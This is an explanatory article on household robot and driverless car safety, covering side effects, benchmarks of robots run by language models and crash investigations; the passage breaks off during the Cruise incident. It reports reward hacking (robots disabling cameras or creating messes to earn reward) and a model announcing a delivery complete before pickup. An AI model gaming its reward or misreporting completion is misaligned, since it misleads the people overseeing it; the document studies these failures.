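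Mistakes also affect the maker and the owner differently. An owner sees a strip of missed dust after every run, and reviewers measure how much floor a robot covers. Ruined rugs are rare and the owner pays for them, and safety failures hardly affected the star ratings in the Amazon reviews. The same threshold also has to work in homes with and without puppies. Asking owners about pets during set-up and adjusting the threshold to match would be a cheap improvement.

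In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to a robot's whole route. For every person or object nearby, they multiply the probability that a failure would cause harm by a score for how severe the harm would be. They add up the results, multiply the total by an adjustable weight, and add a penalty for the movement itself. A robot carrying hot water down a hallway would then hold the bottle on the side away from a person. Large no-go zones around everything would also protect people, but they would close off much of a small home.

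In simulation, the researchers compared four routes for an arm moving an object across a table. They ran each route 60 times, with a 25% chance per run that the arm would drop the object. The route with the lowest combined cost had the highest average harm score, 5.6, while a slightly longer route scored 0.4. By their figures, raising the safety weight from 1 to 1.2 would have selected the longer route. Each route had only about 15 drops, so chance may explain some of the difference. The method also depends on the robot identifying every object correctly. If the robot records waste as floor, the severity score for driving over the waste is zero.

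### A goal with gaps in it

Amodei and colleagues also used their imaginary robot to show how pursuing a goal can cause damage. They assume that the robot learns by trial and error and repeats whatever earns it a reward. If it is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, and a vase of water stands on the quickest path, it will probably knock the vase over. The broken vase is a side effect, like the mess in Newton's house. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage sockets, walls and many other things in the room.

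A more general approach is to penalise any change to the room. If the program compares the room with its original state, the robot also has a reason to undo other people's changes, such as by putting back a chair that someone has just moved. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), most proposals therefore compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The paper provides small simulated worlds for testing such ideas. In one of them, the reward depends only on reaching a goal, but a separate score deducts 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where nobody can get it out.

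This approach is harder to apply to a cleaning robot, because removing dirt is also a change. The penalty has to exempt dirt, which the robot must then recognise correctly. The penalty also applies only to changes the robot detects. Newton's Roomba detected none, so even a huge penalty for spoiling rugs would not have applied that night. The imaginary robot has a bad goal but a correct record of the vase, whereas Newton's Roomba also had an incorrect record of its surroundings, so a better goal alone would not have saved the rug.

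A robot can also satisfy its measure of success without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make new ones. If designers notice that clean offices use more bleach and reward the robot for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues trace much of this problem to the robot's imperfect sensors, which are its only way to confirm that a room is clean.

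These examples are invented, but the paper cites a real case in which a program that evolved electronic circuits was supposed to produce one that kept time. It instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Household vacuums mostly follow rules their designers wrote, so they are unlikely to discover tricks like this, but they can still use a poor measure of success. For example, a map that colours in the floor as the robot covers it would have shown Newton's living room as clean.

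Learning by trial and error carries its own danger because the robot has to try actions before it knows their results. The imaginary robot can safely experiment with ways of mopping, but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Designers can forbid such actions in advance. Amodei and colleagues say this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is rarely true of a home. Practice in simulation also helps, but only with hazards the simulator includes. The danger matters more for robot arms that learn new tasks than for today's vacuums.

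### No sensor for the harm

A thermostat can start with a poor estimate of how much heat a room needs and still reach the right temperature, because it keeps measuring the result. Engineers call this feedback. Newton's robot had no feedback about the floor behind it, so the damage grew as long as the robot kept moving.

Even a poor sensor could have limited the damage. If a rear-facing sensor had a 20% chance each minute of detecting the smear, the robot would stop after five minutes on average, and the chance that it was still spreading waste after half an hour would be about 0.1%. This assumes that missing the smear in one minute doesn't make the sensor more likely to miss it in the next. The assumption fails for a camera that can't distinguish a brown smear from a brown carpet, because it will miss the smear for the whole run.

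A robot's confidence in its own movements is a poor substitute for feedback. Zollo and Zemel found that the gap in confidence between successful and failed runs tended to close again late in a task. After an irreversible mistake, the chance of success is close to zero, but the model may still assign a high probability to its next movement. Similarly, a robot vacuum can plan an excellent path through a soiled room and still spread the mess.

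Some hazards don't show up on camera. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handing someone a glass. A hot glass can look almost exactly like a cold one, and the robot can grasp both equally well. To avoid burning the person, the robot needs a temperature sensor, even though handing over the glass doesn't require one.

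Missing feedback also makes the robot's mistakes slower to fix. If the robot logs a run as complete and the owner then has to scrub the floor, a company that trained its next model on those logs would count the run as a success.

### The lamp and the paint-stained cloth

Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published their paper in October 2026. They use "open-world safety" to mean that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in situations its developers never anticipated, including when it can't finish the task. The paper uses household scenes as thought experiments and reports no new experiments. Its main contribution is to show how a robot can cause harm even when every part works as designed.

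In one example, somebody asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot may recognise both objects perfectly and plan a path on which its arm touches only the lamp, but when it lifts the lamp, the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. The robot has misperceived how the objects are connected, which a list of objects and their positions doesn't show.

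Tsai and colleagues support this with earlier trials of a four-legged robot that used a system called CORE, which works out from camera images where the robot may safely go. In 30 trials, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or drawing a boundary in the wrong place, not from crossing a correct one. This is a small sample from one system, but it suggests that enforcing the boundaries better would not have helped much.

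In another scene, a robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, and a new request interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, somebody asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is now folded, so a clean one and a stained one would look the same, even in a current photograph. The task record may say "cleaned" because the robot had started to clean the cloth. The robot's information was once good enough but is now out of date. It needs a record for that particular cloth, and it should change the record only after inspecting the cloth. A mopping vacuum has a simpler version of this problem after it crosses a suspicious patch, because its pad may be dirty.

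A robot can also have the right rule but be unable to follow it. If it detects a person in its path too late, it may not be able to avoid hitting them without spilling the drink it is carrying. Safety then depends on what the robot did a second earlier, when it could still have slowed down gently.

### When stopping does the harm

Stopping is usually the safest fallback for a vacuum on a dry floor, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) notes that suddenly ceasing to act can have serious consequences when a robot is carrying a heavy box. In 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the road while pulling over.

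Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment that measures the problem. In *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) had a robot arm move an open container, 80 mm across and filled with water to a depth of 100 mm, along a looping path. They triggered an emergency stop at about the fastest point. A program that did not account for the liquid stopped the arm in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A program that predicted the water's movement took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees, slightly over the limit of 5 degrees.

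Based on the speeds in the paper, the container was moving at about half a metre per second, so with steady braking the extra 0.14 seconds would add roughly 3 cm to its travel. That is a good trade unless someone's hand is within that distance.

The gentler stop depends on knowing about the load. Hynninen and Kyrki model the water as a pendulum whose length depends on the container's width and the water's depth. When they deliberately made the pendulum 50% too long, the arm braked too hard and the water tilted by 8.1 degrees, compared with the 5.5 predicted by their simulation. With a pendulum 50% too short, the tilt was 1.8 degrees and the stop took 0.99 seconds. On this evidence, a robot that is unsure of the right length should err towards a shorter pendulum, but the results come from one path and one container. The method also assumes that braking is equally safe in every direction, which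 isn't true if a person is standing on one side.

A vacuum's fallback behavior can also spread a mess. If the robot detects waste on its wheels and drives back to its dock, it leaves another trail across the house. It would do less harm by stopping where it is and sending the owner a message.

### How well the remedies work

Tsai and colleagues suggest that when the robot can't see whether the cord passes through the pitcher's handle, it should move the camera and look again. This is easy and often enough, because a side view may show where the cord runs. A second look doesn't help with the hot glass, and it helps with the cord only if the robot has already identified the cord's position as important. If the robot gives a soiled patch a 94% chance of being floor, nothing prompts it to look again.

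Asking a person for help has a similar weakness, although Huang and colleagues found that it can work well. Their simulated arm succeeded in 88.7% of 300 runs without help. When an expert controller took over briefly in the 10% of runs with the worst confidence scores, success rose to 94.7%. Helping in a random 9% of runs raised it only to 89.7%. But the researchers picked the runs after seeing each one in full, which a working robot can't do. When the controller helped in 30% of runs, success was only 92.0%. That lower rate may be due to chance, or it may mean that interruptions do some harm.

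At home, the person a robot asks for help has other things to do. A vacuum that passed 50 objects per run and asked about 10% of them would send five questions a night, and the owner would probably turn off the notifications within a week. Newton's robot started at 1:30 in the morning, when nobody was awake to answer. The robot therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. This is easy for a vacuum, which can skip the patch and send a photograph, but an arm holding a full pan has to put it down first.

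A robot that treated everything unknown as unsafe would not need to ask. Vacuums already follow this rule when they treat a black rug as a drop. Some owners respond by taping over the cliff sensors, which also removes the protection at real stairs, so a rule that causes too many false alarms can leave a home less safe than a milder rule would. Treating the unknown as unsafe also helps only with what the robot has marked as unknown. In the experiment by Hein and colleagues, most of the house numbers would have passed as familiar.

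Tsai and colleagues propose a narrower version. The robot first tries to find out the missing fact. If it can't, it either takes only actions that would be safe under every remaining possibility or puts off the task. It leaves the lamp where it is, but can still dust the shelf. It keeps the restriction on the cloth until an inspection or a reliable confirmation shows that the cloth is safe to use. This approach is sound as long as the robot can tell that cloth from a similar one and can check it. Otherwise, the robot will gradually stop using every cloth in the house.

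A second, independent safety check can catch what the main program misses. If two detectors each miss 10% of pet waste piles and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of piles get past both. If they share a camera, both may miss the same piles, such as those that match the carpet, and the combined miss rate could be close to 10%. A bumper and a camera have different weaknesses, but neither detects a soft pile that looks like carpet. To catch that pile, the second detector would have to measure something else, such as moisture or smell.

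The proposed tests for these remedies compare matched cases. For the lamp, the tester keeps the request and the positions of both objects the same and changes only whether the cord is caught on the pitcher. A robot that refuses to move any lamp will always protect the pitcher, so the tester needs the trials with a free cord to detect that it is no longer useful. For the cloth, the robot meets the same folded cloth after a complete wash, after an interrupted wash, and when its records show a wash that never happened. The tester then measures how much paint ends up on a piece of white fabric.

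## Trials of household robots run by large AI models

A large AI model can recognise far more objects than the program in a robot vacuum, and trials from 2025 and 2026 suggest that putting one in charge of a household robot prevents some mistakes. The newest models follow unusual requests well and steer reliably around boxes. But robots run by large models still hit furniture, break dishes and walk past the object they are looking for. In one set of tests, a model could rank the hazards correctly when asked, yet the robot's movements hardly reflected the ranking.

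### Planners and movement models

Some robots use a language model as a planner. Given a request and a photograph or map, the model picks a command such as "drive forward" or "go to this point", which ordinary navigation software carries out. An early example was SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, its language model could infer that cleaning up a spill means first getting a rag and going to the spill.

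Other robots use a vision-language-action model, which usually learns its movements from recorded demonstrations. Figure and Google DeepMind combine the two designs, using a language model to plan the task and a vision-language-action model to move the robot (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, *Butter-Bench*, 2025). The planner is often fairly small, because small models answer faster.

A planner often outputs its reasoning as text, so researchers can read where it went wrong. Because a vision-language-action model typically outputs only movements, researchers have to work out its errors from video.

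### Passing the butter

Butter-Bench tests the planner on its own. Sharrock and colleagues at the company Andon Labs used a robot so simple that it needed no movement model. The robot, a TurtleBot 4, has an iRobot base much like a robot vacuum's, a camera, a lidar and standard mapping software. It has no arms, so people put things on its tray. The language model could make it drive, turn, go to a point on the map, take a photograph, wait or dock, and could exchange messages with people in the office.

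The full job was to fetch butter from the kitchen, deliver it to someone and return to the dock within 15 minutes. Five shorter tasks tested parts of it. Six models from 2025 tried each task five times. For comparison, three people who didn't know the office or the tasks in advance steered the same robot through a web page. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | People |
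|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pickup | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 m | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

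The order of the top models means little, because Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11. The gap between models and people is much too large to be due to chance. If each person did each task once, people succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 100% for their success rate. Gemini's interval is 23% to 59%.

In the task that every model failed, the map marked a desk where the recipient no longer sat. The robot's camera could have shown that nobody was there, but the models relied on the outdated map, and none asked where the person had gone or kept looking. A cleaning robot might make the same mistake by relying on an outdated log entry that a cloth is clean. The models did almost as badly at waiting for someone to pick up the butter. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds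 later, before anyone could have taken it.

The package task produced a more forgivable failure. Claude Opus 4.1 suspected the right paper bag, which had a label about keeping food cold. It turned the robot for a better look but went too far, lost track of the packages and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues had to score this as a failure, though they point out that gathering more information is often better than answering too confidently.

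Claude scored 60% on the kitchen route, the highest of any model, but that score overstates its skill. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, even when walls were in the way. After enough failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted around the corner by accident and ended up close enough to finish.

During development, the models also sent the wheeled robot down stairs. They began to avoid stairs once the researchers told them the robot had wheels, but sometimes failed to tell stairs from a ramp. In one case, a model drove the robot off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning to people. *LLM robots can't pass butter*, a post about the same project, notes that the robot could solve mathematics problems that nobody at the company could. An ordinary robot vacuum has cliff sensors that usually prevent falls down stairs without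 having to recognize the stairs.

In another incident, a sensible fallback failed. The charging dock malfunctioned while the robot's battery was low, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, at first recommended that a person check the dock. The program running the model only repeated the instruction to dock. After about twenty failed attempts, the model was writing pages of mock error messages and song lyrics. The researchers couldn't reproduce this with newer models, but better models would not fix a program that doesn't pass requests for help to anyone.

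### Models from late 2026

Much stronger models have replaced all six in the table. The closest recent comparison is a test that the firm Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026. Nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid while separate software kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, scored 46.

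All nine models earned full marks for steering through a warehouse without moving the packages in it. They did far worse at handling objects. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. In a separate experiment, the testers gave the robot a dish and told each model that the dish was fragile. Seven of the nine models broke it at least once.

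This is clear progress in moving around a room, but it doesn't show how the new models would do on Butter-Bench. The warehouse task needs no social judgement, and none of the tasks Laurente-Ticong describes involves noticing that a person has left.

General models have also overtaken specialised ones on some tests of robot arms. In a simulated test by Nvidia, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of trials without training on robot data, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised model on the test's leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia did not run it itself. The two specialised models Nvidia ran scored 36.8% and 28.0%.

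Astra's result cost about $36.40 in computing for each successful task. A simpler set-up reached 66.3% for $1.96 per success, but it took an average of 18.6 seconds per response, while the specialised models respond in milliseconds. Even at a slow 0.3 m per second, a robot would travel more than 5 m in 18.6 seconds, so it has to stand still while it waits. That delay is tolerable when it is stacking blocks, but not when a dog runs across its path.

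Better software around the model can shorten these delays. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra controlled real robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. New controls let the same model send several commands at once and adjust the arms' speed. Successes rose from 5 in 10 attempts to 10 in 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. According to unwire.hk, Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University thinks robots will still need small, specialised models that run on board without a constant internet connection.

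### Ten kinds of failure in household chores

BEHAVIOR-1K is a set of 1,000 simulated household activities, from putting away shoes to cooking bacon. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the vision-language-action system that won a 2025 competition on 50 of these activities. Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings, ten for each activity, and sorted the failures into ten categories.

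Four categories involved handling objects: failing to grasp something, carrying it badly, putting it in the wrong place, and failing at a particular skill such as opening a door. Two involved movement: navigation failures and collisions. In another three, the robot confused one object with another, did the steps in the wrong order, or mixed up two tasks. It once put a piece of chicken on a shoe rack, and it also put a shoe in the fridge. The last category was stopping abruptly partway through a task.

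Failed grasps affected the most tasks. A flat book, for instance, has to be slid to the edge of a table before a gripper can close on it. Collisions were also common, and almost always involved something other than the object the robot was handling, such as furniture or a container. The rooms were fairly tidy, so clutter doesn't explain the collisions. The robot might even hit the table where it was supposed to put the plates. The system seems to have learned where to move its hand but not how to keep the rest of its body from hitting things.

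The competition's score ignores all this. Each task has a list of N goals, and the score is the share of them that are true at the end:

Q = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Each g is 1 if that goal is met and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. If it puts all three inside but leaves the door open, Q is 3/4, even if it dropped one of them on the way. Rasouli and colleagues propose a stricter score that gives no credit for a goal if the robot dropped or mishandled the object, or left something like a bottle lying on its side. If the robot in the example had dropped one appliance, it would get 2/4 under this score.

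On 20 of the tasks, the stricter rule lowered the winner's average score only from 0.256 to 0.239. This small drop doesn't show that the robot was careful, because a failed goal has no points to lose. The winner damaged or mishandled target objects in 17 of the 20 tasks, often with no effect on its score. A robot also can't drop a plate it never picks up, so a system that got further with each task could do more damage.

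A third score adds a point for every supporting object, such as a chopping board, that neither falls nor moves more than 10 cm. A robot that does nothing therefore gets all of these points. On the cabbage-cooking task, the winner met none of the goals but still scored 0.389. It would have scored 0.556 if it had left the supporting objects alone. The paper also reports the number of damaged or displaced objects separately, which is easier to interpret.

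### Arriving safely

In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) used 625 simulated kitchen trips to distinguish between robots that fail to reach a destination, such as the sink, and robots that hit something on the way, such as a child. They kept the room, route and obstacle position the same and changed only the obstacle, which could be living (a baby or a dog, for example), fragile (a vase) or robust (a rubbish bin).

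One vision-language-action model, a version of π0.5, failed to arrive on 181 of the 625 trips, arrived after a collision on 207, and arrived without one on 237. Its success rate would be 71% if every arrival counted, but nearly half of those arrivals came after a collision. Across four such models, 40.6% to 57.8% of arrivals were collision-free.

Naming the obstacle in the instruction, as in "avoid the baby", barely helped, raising clean arrivals from 237 to 239. When the researchers also told the robot to slow down and keep its distance, clean arrivals fell to 217.

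Robots collided much less often when they used a planner. When a model picked points on a camera image for the robot to drive to, 78% to 90% of arrivals were collision-free. When the model instead wrote a short program that set the planner's distance and speed around each obstacle, 95% to more than 99% were. The models tested were all small or medium-sized open models that could plausibly run on a robot, so the results don't show how the largest models would do.

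To move safely, a robot should avoid collisions and also pass a baby more slowly and at a greater distance than a bin. Bae and colleagues test this by comparing, in pairs, how a robot moves around a bin, a vase and a baby. The score is 1 if all three comparisons follow the expected order, 1/3 if one is reversed, and −1 if all are reversed. They average this score over rooms, routes and seven measures of distance, speed and smoothness. The best program-writing planner scored 0.49, and the planners that picked points scored close to zero. The vision-language-action models scored below zero, though this result is based on only six of the 35 combinations of room and route.

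The researchers then looked for where the caution disappeared. They asked one planner, Qwen3.5-9B, only for a suitable distance and speed for each obstacle, and its answers scored 0.98. When the same model had to write the whole program, the distances and speeds in it scored 0.45 and the robot's movement scored 0.38. Asking for the numbers separately raised their score to 0.97, but the movement still scored only 0.39.

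The remaining problem was that the slow zone lay inside the distance the robot already kept from people. Suppose the model tells a robot with a radius of 30 cm to stay 50 cm from a child and to slow down when its centre is within 60 cm. The centre never gets closer than 80 cm, so the robot never slows down. For this reason, the slow zone had no effect on any trip. When the model chose the distance first and then set the slow zone to match, the slow zone took effect on 59% of trips and the movement score rose to 0.58, but clean arrivals fell from 98.6% to 95.7%.

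A model that can explain why babies need more care than bins may therefore still control a robot that treats them alike. When a robot vacuum spreads dog waste, it has usually failed to recognise the hazard. Here much of the recognition worked, but the system failed to translate it into appropriate movement.

### Walking past the goal

Robots can still fail to recognize the object they are looking for. In *Stopwatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied robots that search an unfamiliar simulated home for a named object, such as a towel, and must stop beside it. One model had learned to search well but often couldn't tell that it had arrived. It came within 25 cm of the object in 76% of its searches but succeeded in only 52%, mostly because it walked past. When the researchers told it at every step which objects were in view and how far away the goal was, it succeeded in 89%.

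The likely reason is that every training demonstration contains many examples of exploring but only one of stopping, and only for the kinds of object in the training set. Exploring looks much the same whatever the goal is, but the robot has to recognise the goal to know when to stop.

The researchers therefore trained a second model to identify what was in view and estimate how far away the goal was. The combined system succeeded in 69.6% of searches for unfamiliar kinds of object, compared with 60.8% for the best competing system. Misjudging whether the goal was visible caused 43% of the remaining failures, and misjudging its distance caused 26%. The visibility errors included false alarms, such as detecting a towel that wasn't there, and missed detections. Small or thin objects such as hangers, bottles and books were the hardest.

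Liu and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra in place of their own recognition model. Astra detected the goal in 95.9% of the images that showed it, compared with 77.9% for their model. When both were given correct distances, Astra succeeded in 81.4% of searches and their model in 78.6%. But even the fastest version of Astra took 9.3 seconds per step, compared with one second for their model. The smaller GPT-6 Luna also detected more goals than their model, but it succeeded in only 72.9% of searches because it reported too many objects that weren't there.

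### When a robot drops what it is carrying

Even a robot that recognizes everything correctly can lose its grip or its power. Nguyen and colleagues developed a route-planning method that weighs the harm such a failure would do, and built a simulator called FailBench to test it. FailBench can lock or loosen a joint, distort a sensor reading, weaken the gripper or cut the power in the middle of a movement. It then records what the robot hits and how hard.

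The method predicts harm by measuring how much the carried object, seen from above, overlaps with each thing below it. It divides the overlap once by the area of the carried object and once by the area of the thing below, and uses the larger result as the probability of a damaging hit. The probability is 25% if a quarter of a cup is above a laptop, and 100% if the whole cup is. The method then multiplies the probability by a severity score, which the researchers set by hand at 10 for precious objects and 2 for ordinary ones.

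The test of four arm paths described earlier covered only dropped objects. The predictions were correct about which path was safest and which was most harmful. But two paths with nearly equal predicted harm, 0.347 and 0.363, had average measured harm of 3.33 and 0.4, though chance may explain some of the gap. The method does not model how a dropped object rolls or bounces. A collapsing arm or a falling robot would be harder to predict and would probably do more damage in a home.

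### Smooth mistakes

How closely people watch a robot depends partly on how it has failed before. In the betting experiment described earlier, *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. A person secretly steered the arm to make it fail in a particular way. The researchers combined each participant's bet and stated confidence into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

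The score fell by an average of 3.4 points when the arm fumbled the bottle and by 2.5 when it froze for 15 seconds. It fell by 1.7 when the arm put a marker pen in a mug instead, and by 0.7 when the arm threw away a stapler. When the arm threw away a reusable thermos, the score rose by 0.2, and 42% of the people who saw this thought the robot had succeeded, even though the bottle was still on the table. Roughly 30 people watched each video, so the differences are uncertain, and the overall comparison narrowly missed the study's own threshold for strong evidence.

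A robot that puts a thermos in the bin does more harm than one that fumbles a bottle. Better movement models could remove the clumsiness that alerts owners and so make them less careful. After two more videos, in both of which the robot succeeded, 95% of participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence.

### Simulators, staged tests and company trials

Simulation makes it possible to repeat a trip with only the obstacle changed, and to run a robot into a simulated baby 200 times without hurting anyone. It is good for finding faults, such as the slow zone that never took effect, but less reliable for predicting how often a robot would fail in a real home. Most objects in BEHAVIOR-1K are rigid and its liquids are only roughly realistic, so it is poorly suited to testing how a robot handles a soft pile of dog waste. Rasouli and colleagues found that the winning system's scores changed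 by more than 27% on three tasks when they ran the same published model again. They suspect that tiny differences in lighting and shadows caused the changes.

The scoring can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues found that a standard search test counted it as a failure when a robot stopped at a couch that was labeled "sofa". They removed 23% of the searches in one part of the test because of faulty labels. After these corrections, the success rate of the program that had produced the training demonstrations rose from 72% to 96%.

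Rankings also depend on which tasks the designers include. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, because it did well on puzzles such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, though it struggled with precise movements. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that adding a couple more precision tasks could have put another model first. The same article describes a walking robot from Fauna Robotics that could handle almost every floor but had trouble with an unusually rough, high-friction carpet, after which the company bought many carpets.

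Staged tests with a real robot expose it to problems nobody planned, such as the broken dock and the stairs in the Butter-Bench office. But Butter-Bench used only one office, with the same lighting and objects each time, and five attempts per task.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of household challenges for humanoid robots, starting with tasks such as opening a door with a round knob. He thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots met the challenges within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. That is good evidence of fast progress, but a company video of a successful attempt can only prove that the robot managed the task at least once. It can't show how many attempts came before, or what the robot knocked over during them.

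On 17 September 2026, Figure reported that its humanoid robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes where they had not trained, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The tasks included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%, so the recordings helped. At 56%, a robot that attempted one such chore a day would leave about three unfinished each week. Figure ran the trials itself, and Market Business News gives no count of damaged objects or collisions.

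Figure's longer record comes from a BMW factory, where an earlier model of its robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. BMW added barriers and partitions for the pilot, so the setting was structured and the results are weak evidence of how the robot would perform in homes.

Remote operation makes trials in homes harder to judge. 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid called NEO and says US deliveries will start in 2026. It promises basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Market Business News gives no figure, from 1X or an independent observer, for how much of NEO's work these experts do. Without that figure, it is unclear whether a clean kitchen is the work of the model or of a skilled remote operator, who is most likely to handle the hardest tasks.

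## Driverless cars: crash investigations and fleet records

Jesse Newton had to work out what his Roomba had done from tread marks and the state of the robot. A driverless car records its sensor readings, classifications and planned movements many times a second. After a serious crash in the United States, federal investigators may spend more than a year studying those records. Waymo, the largest operator, also publishes how far its cars drive, so researchers can estimate how often they crash, but nobody has comparable figures for how often robot vacuums ruin rugs.

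### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software was driving the car, a Volvo with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

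Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 350 feet (107 m) away and doing 44 mph. By the report's figures, the car could have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding the software's ordinary braking limits. The log shows what the software made of her instead:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
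| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its class, which implied a typical goal. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. When a class lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

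Uber's automated driving system never classified the woman it hit as a pedestrian. The NTSB explains that the system wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they routinely encountered them. This gap remained even after Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The system detected the obstacle for more than five seconds before impact. The mistake was making the object's history depend on recognizing what it was. A simpler program could have tracked an unidentified object moving steadily across the road, and that movement would have been good reason to brake. Even 2.6 seconds before impact, a correct prediction would have left about 50 m, still enough to stop.

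### A pause before braking

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for a second. Uber had programmed this pause, called action suppression, for any hazard that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason.

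After the pause, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash completely. It couldn't, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

This rule gave no value to hitting someone more slowly. From the speeds in the log, the car was about 22 m away when the pause began. Braking immediately, within both limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. Uber later removed the pause and raised the second limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. (These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.)

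The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, Volvo's braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the system's pedestrian braking worked only up to 43 mph, about the car's speed at the time.

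The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its log recorded no interaction. Without the logs and the camera facing her, investigators might have had to rely on her account.

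The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Uber crash and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators. The operator in this crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Long stretches in which the software drives well make people stop watching, a problem called automation complacency.

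Uber's revised software kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software recognised the woman at 88 m and braked in time. The simulation is a useful check of the repair, but one known crash can't show how the software would handle a different one. Uber also reported that removing the pause hadn't caused more false alarms. By then, Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, and false alarms are less dangerous at that speed than at 45 mph.

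### How a Cruise taxi misread a collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing against the signal in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) in what was meant to be a safety manoeuvre.

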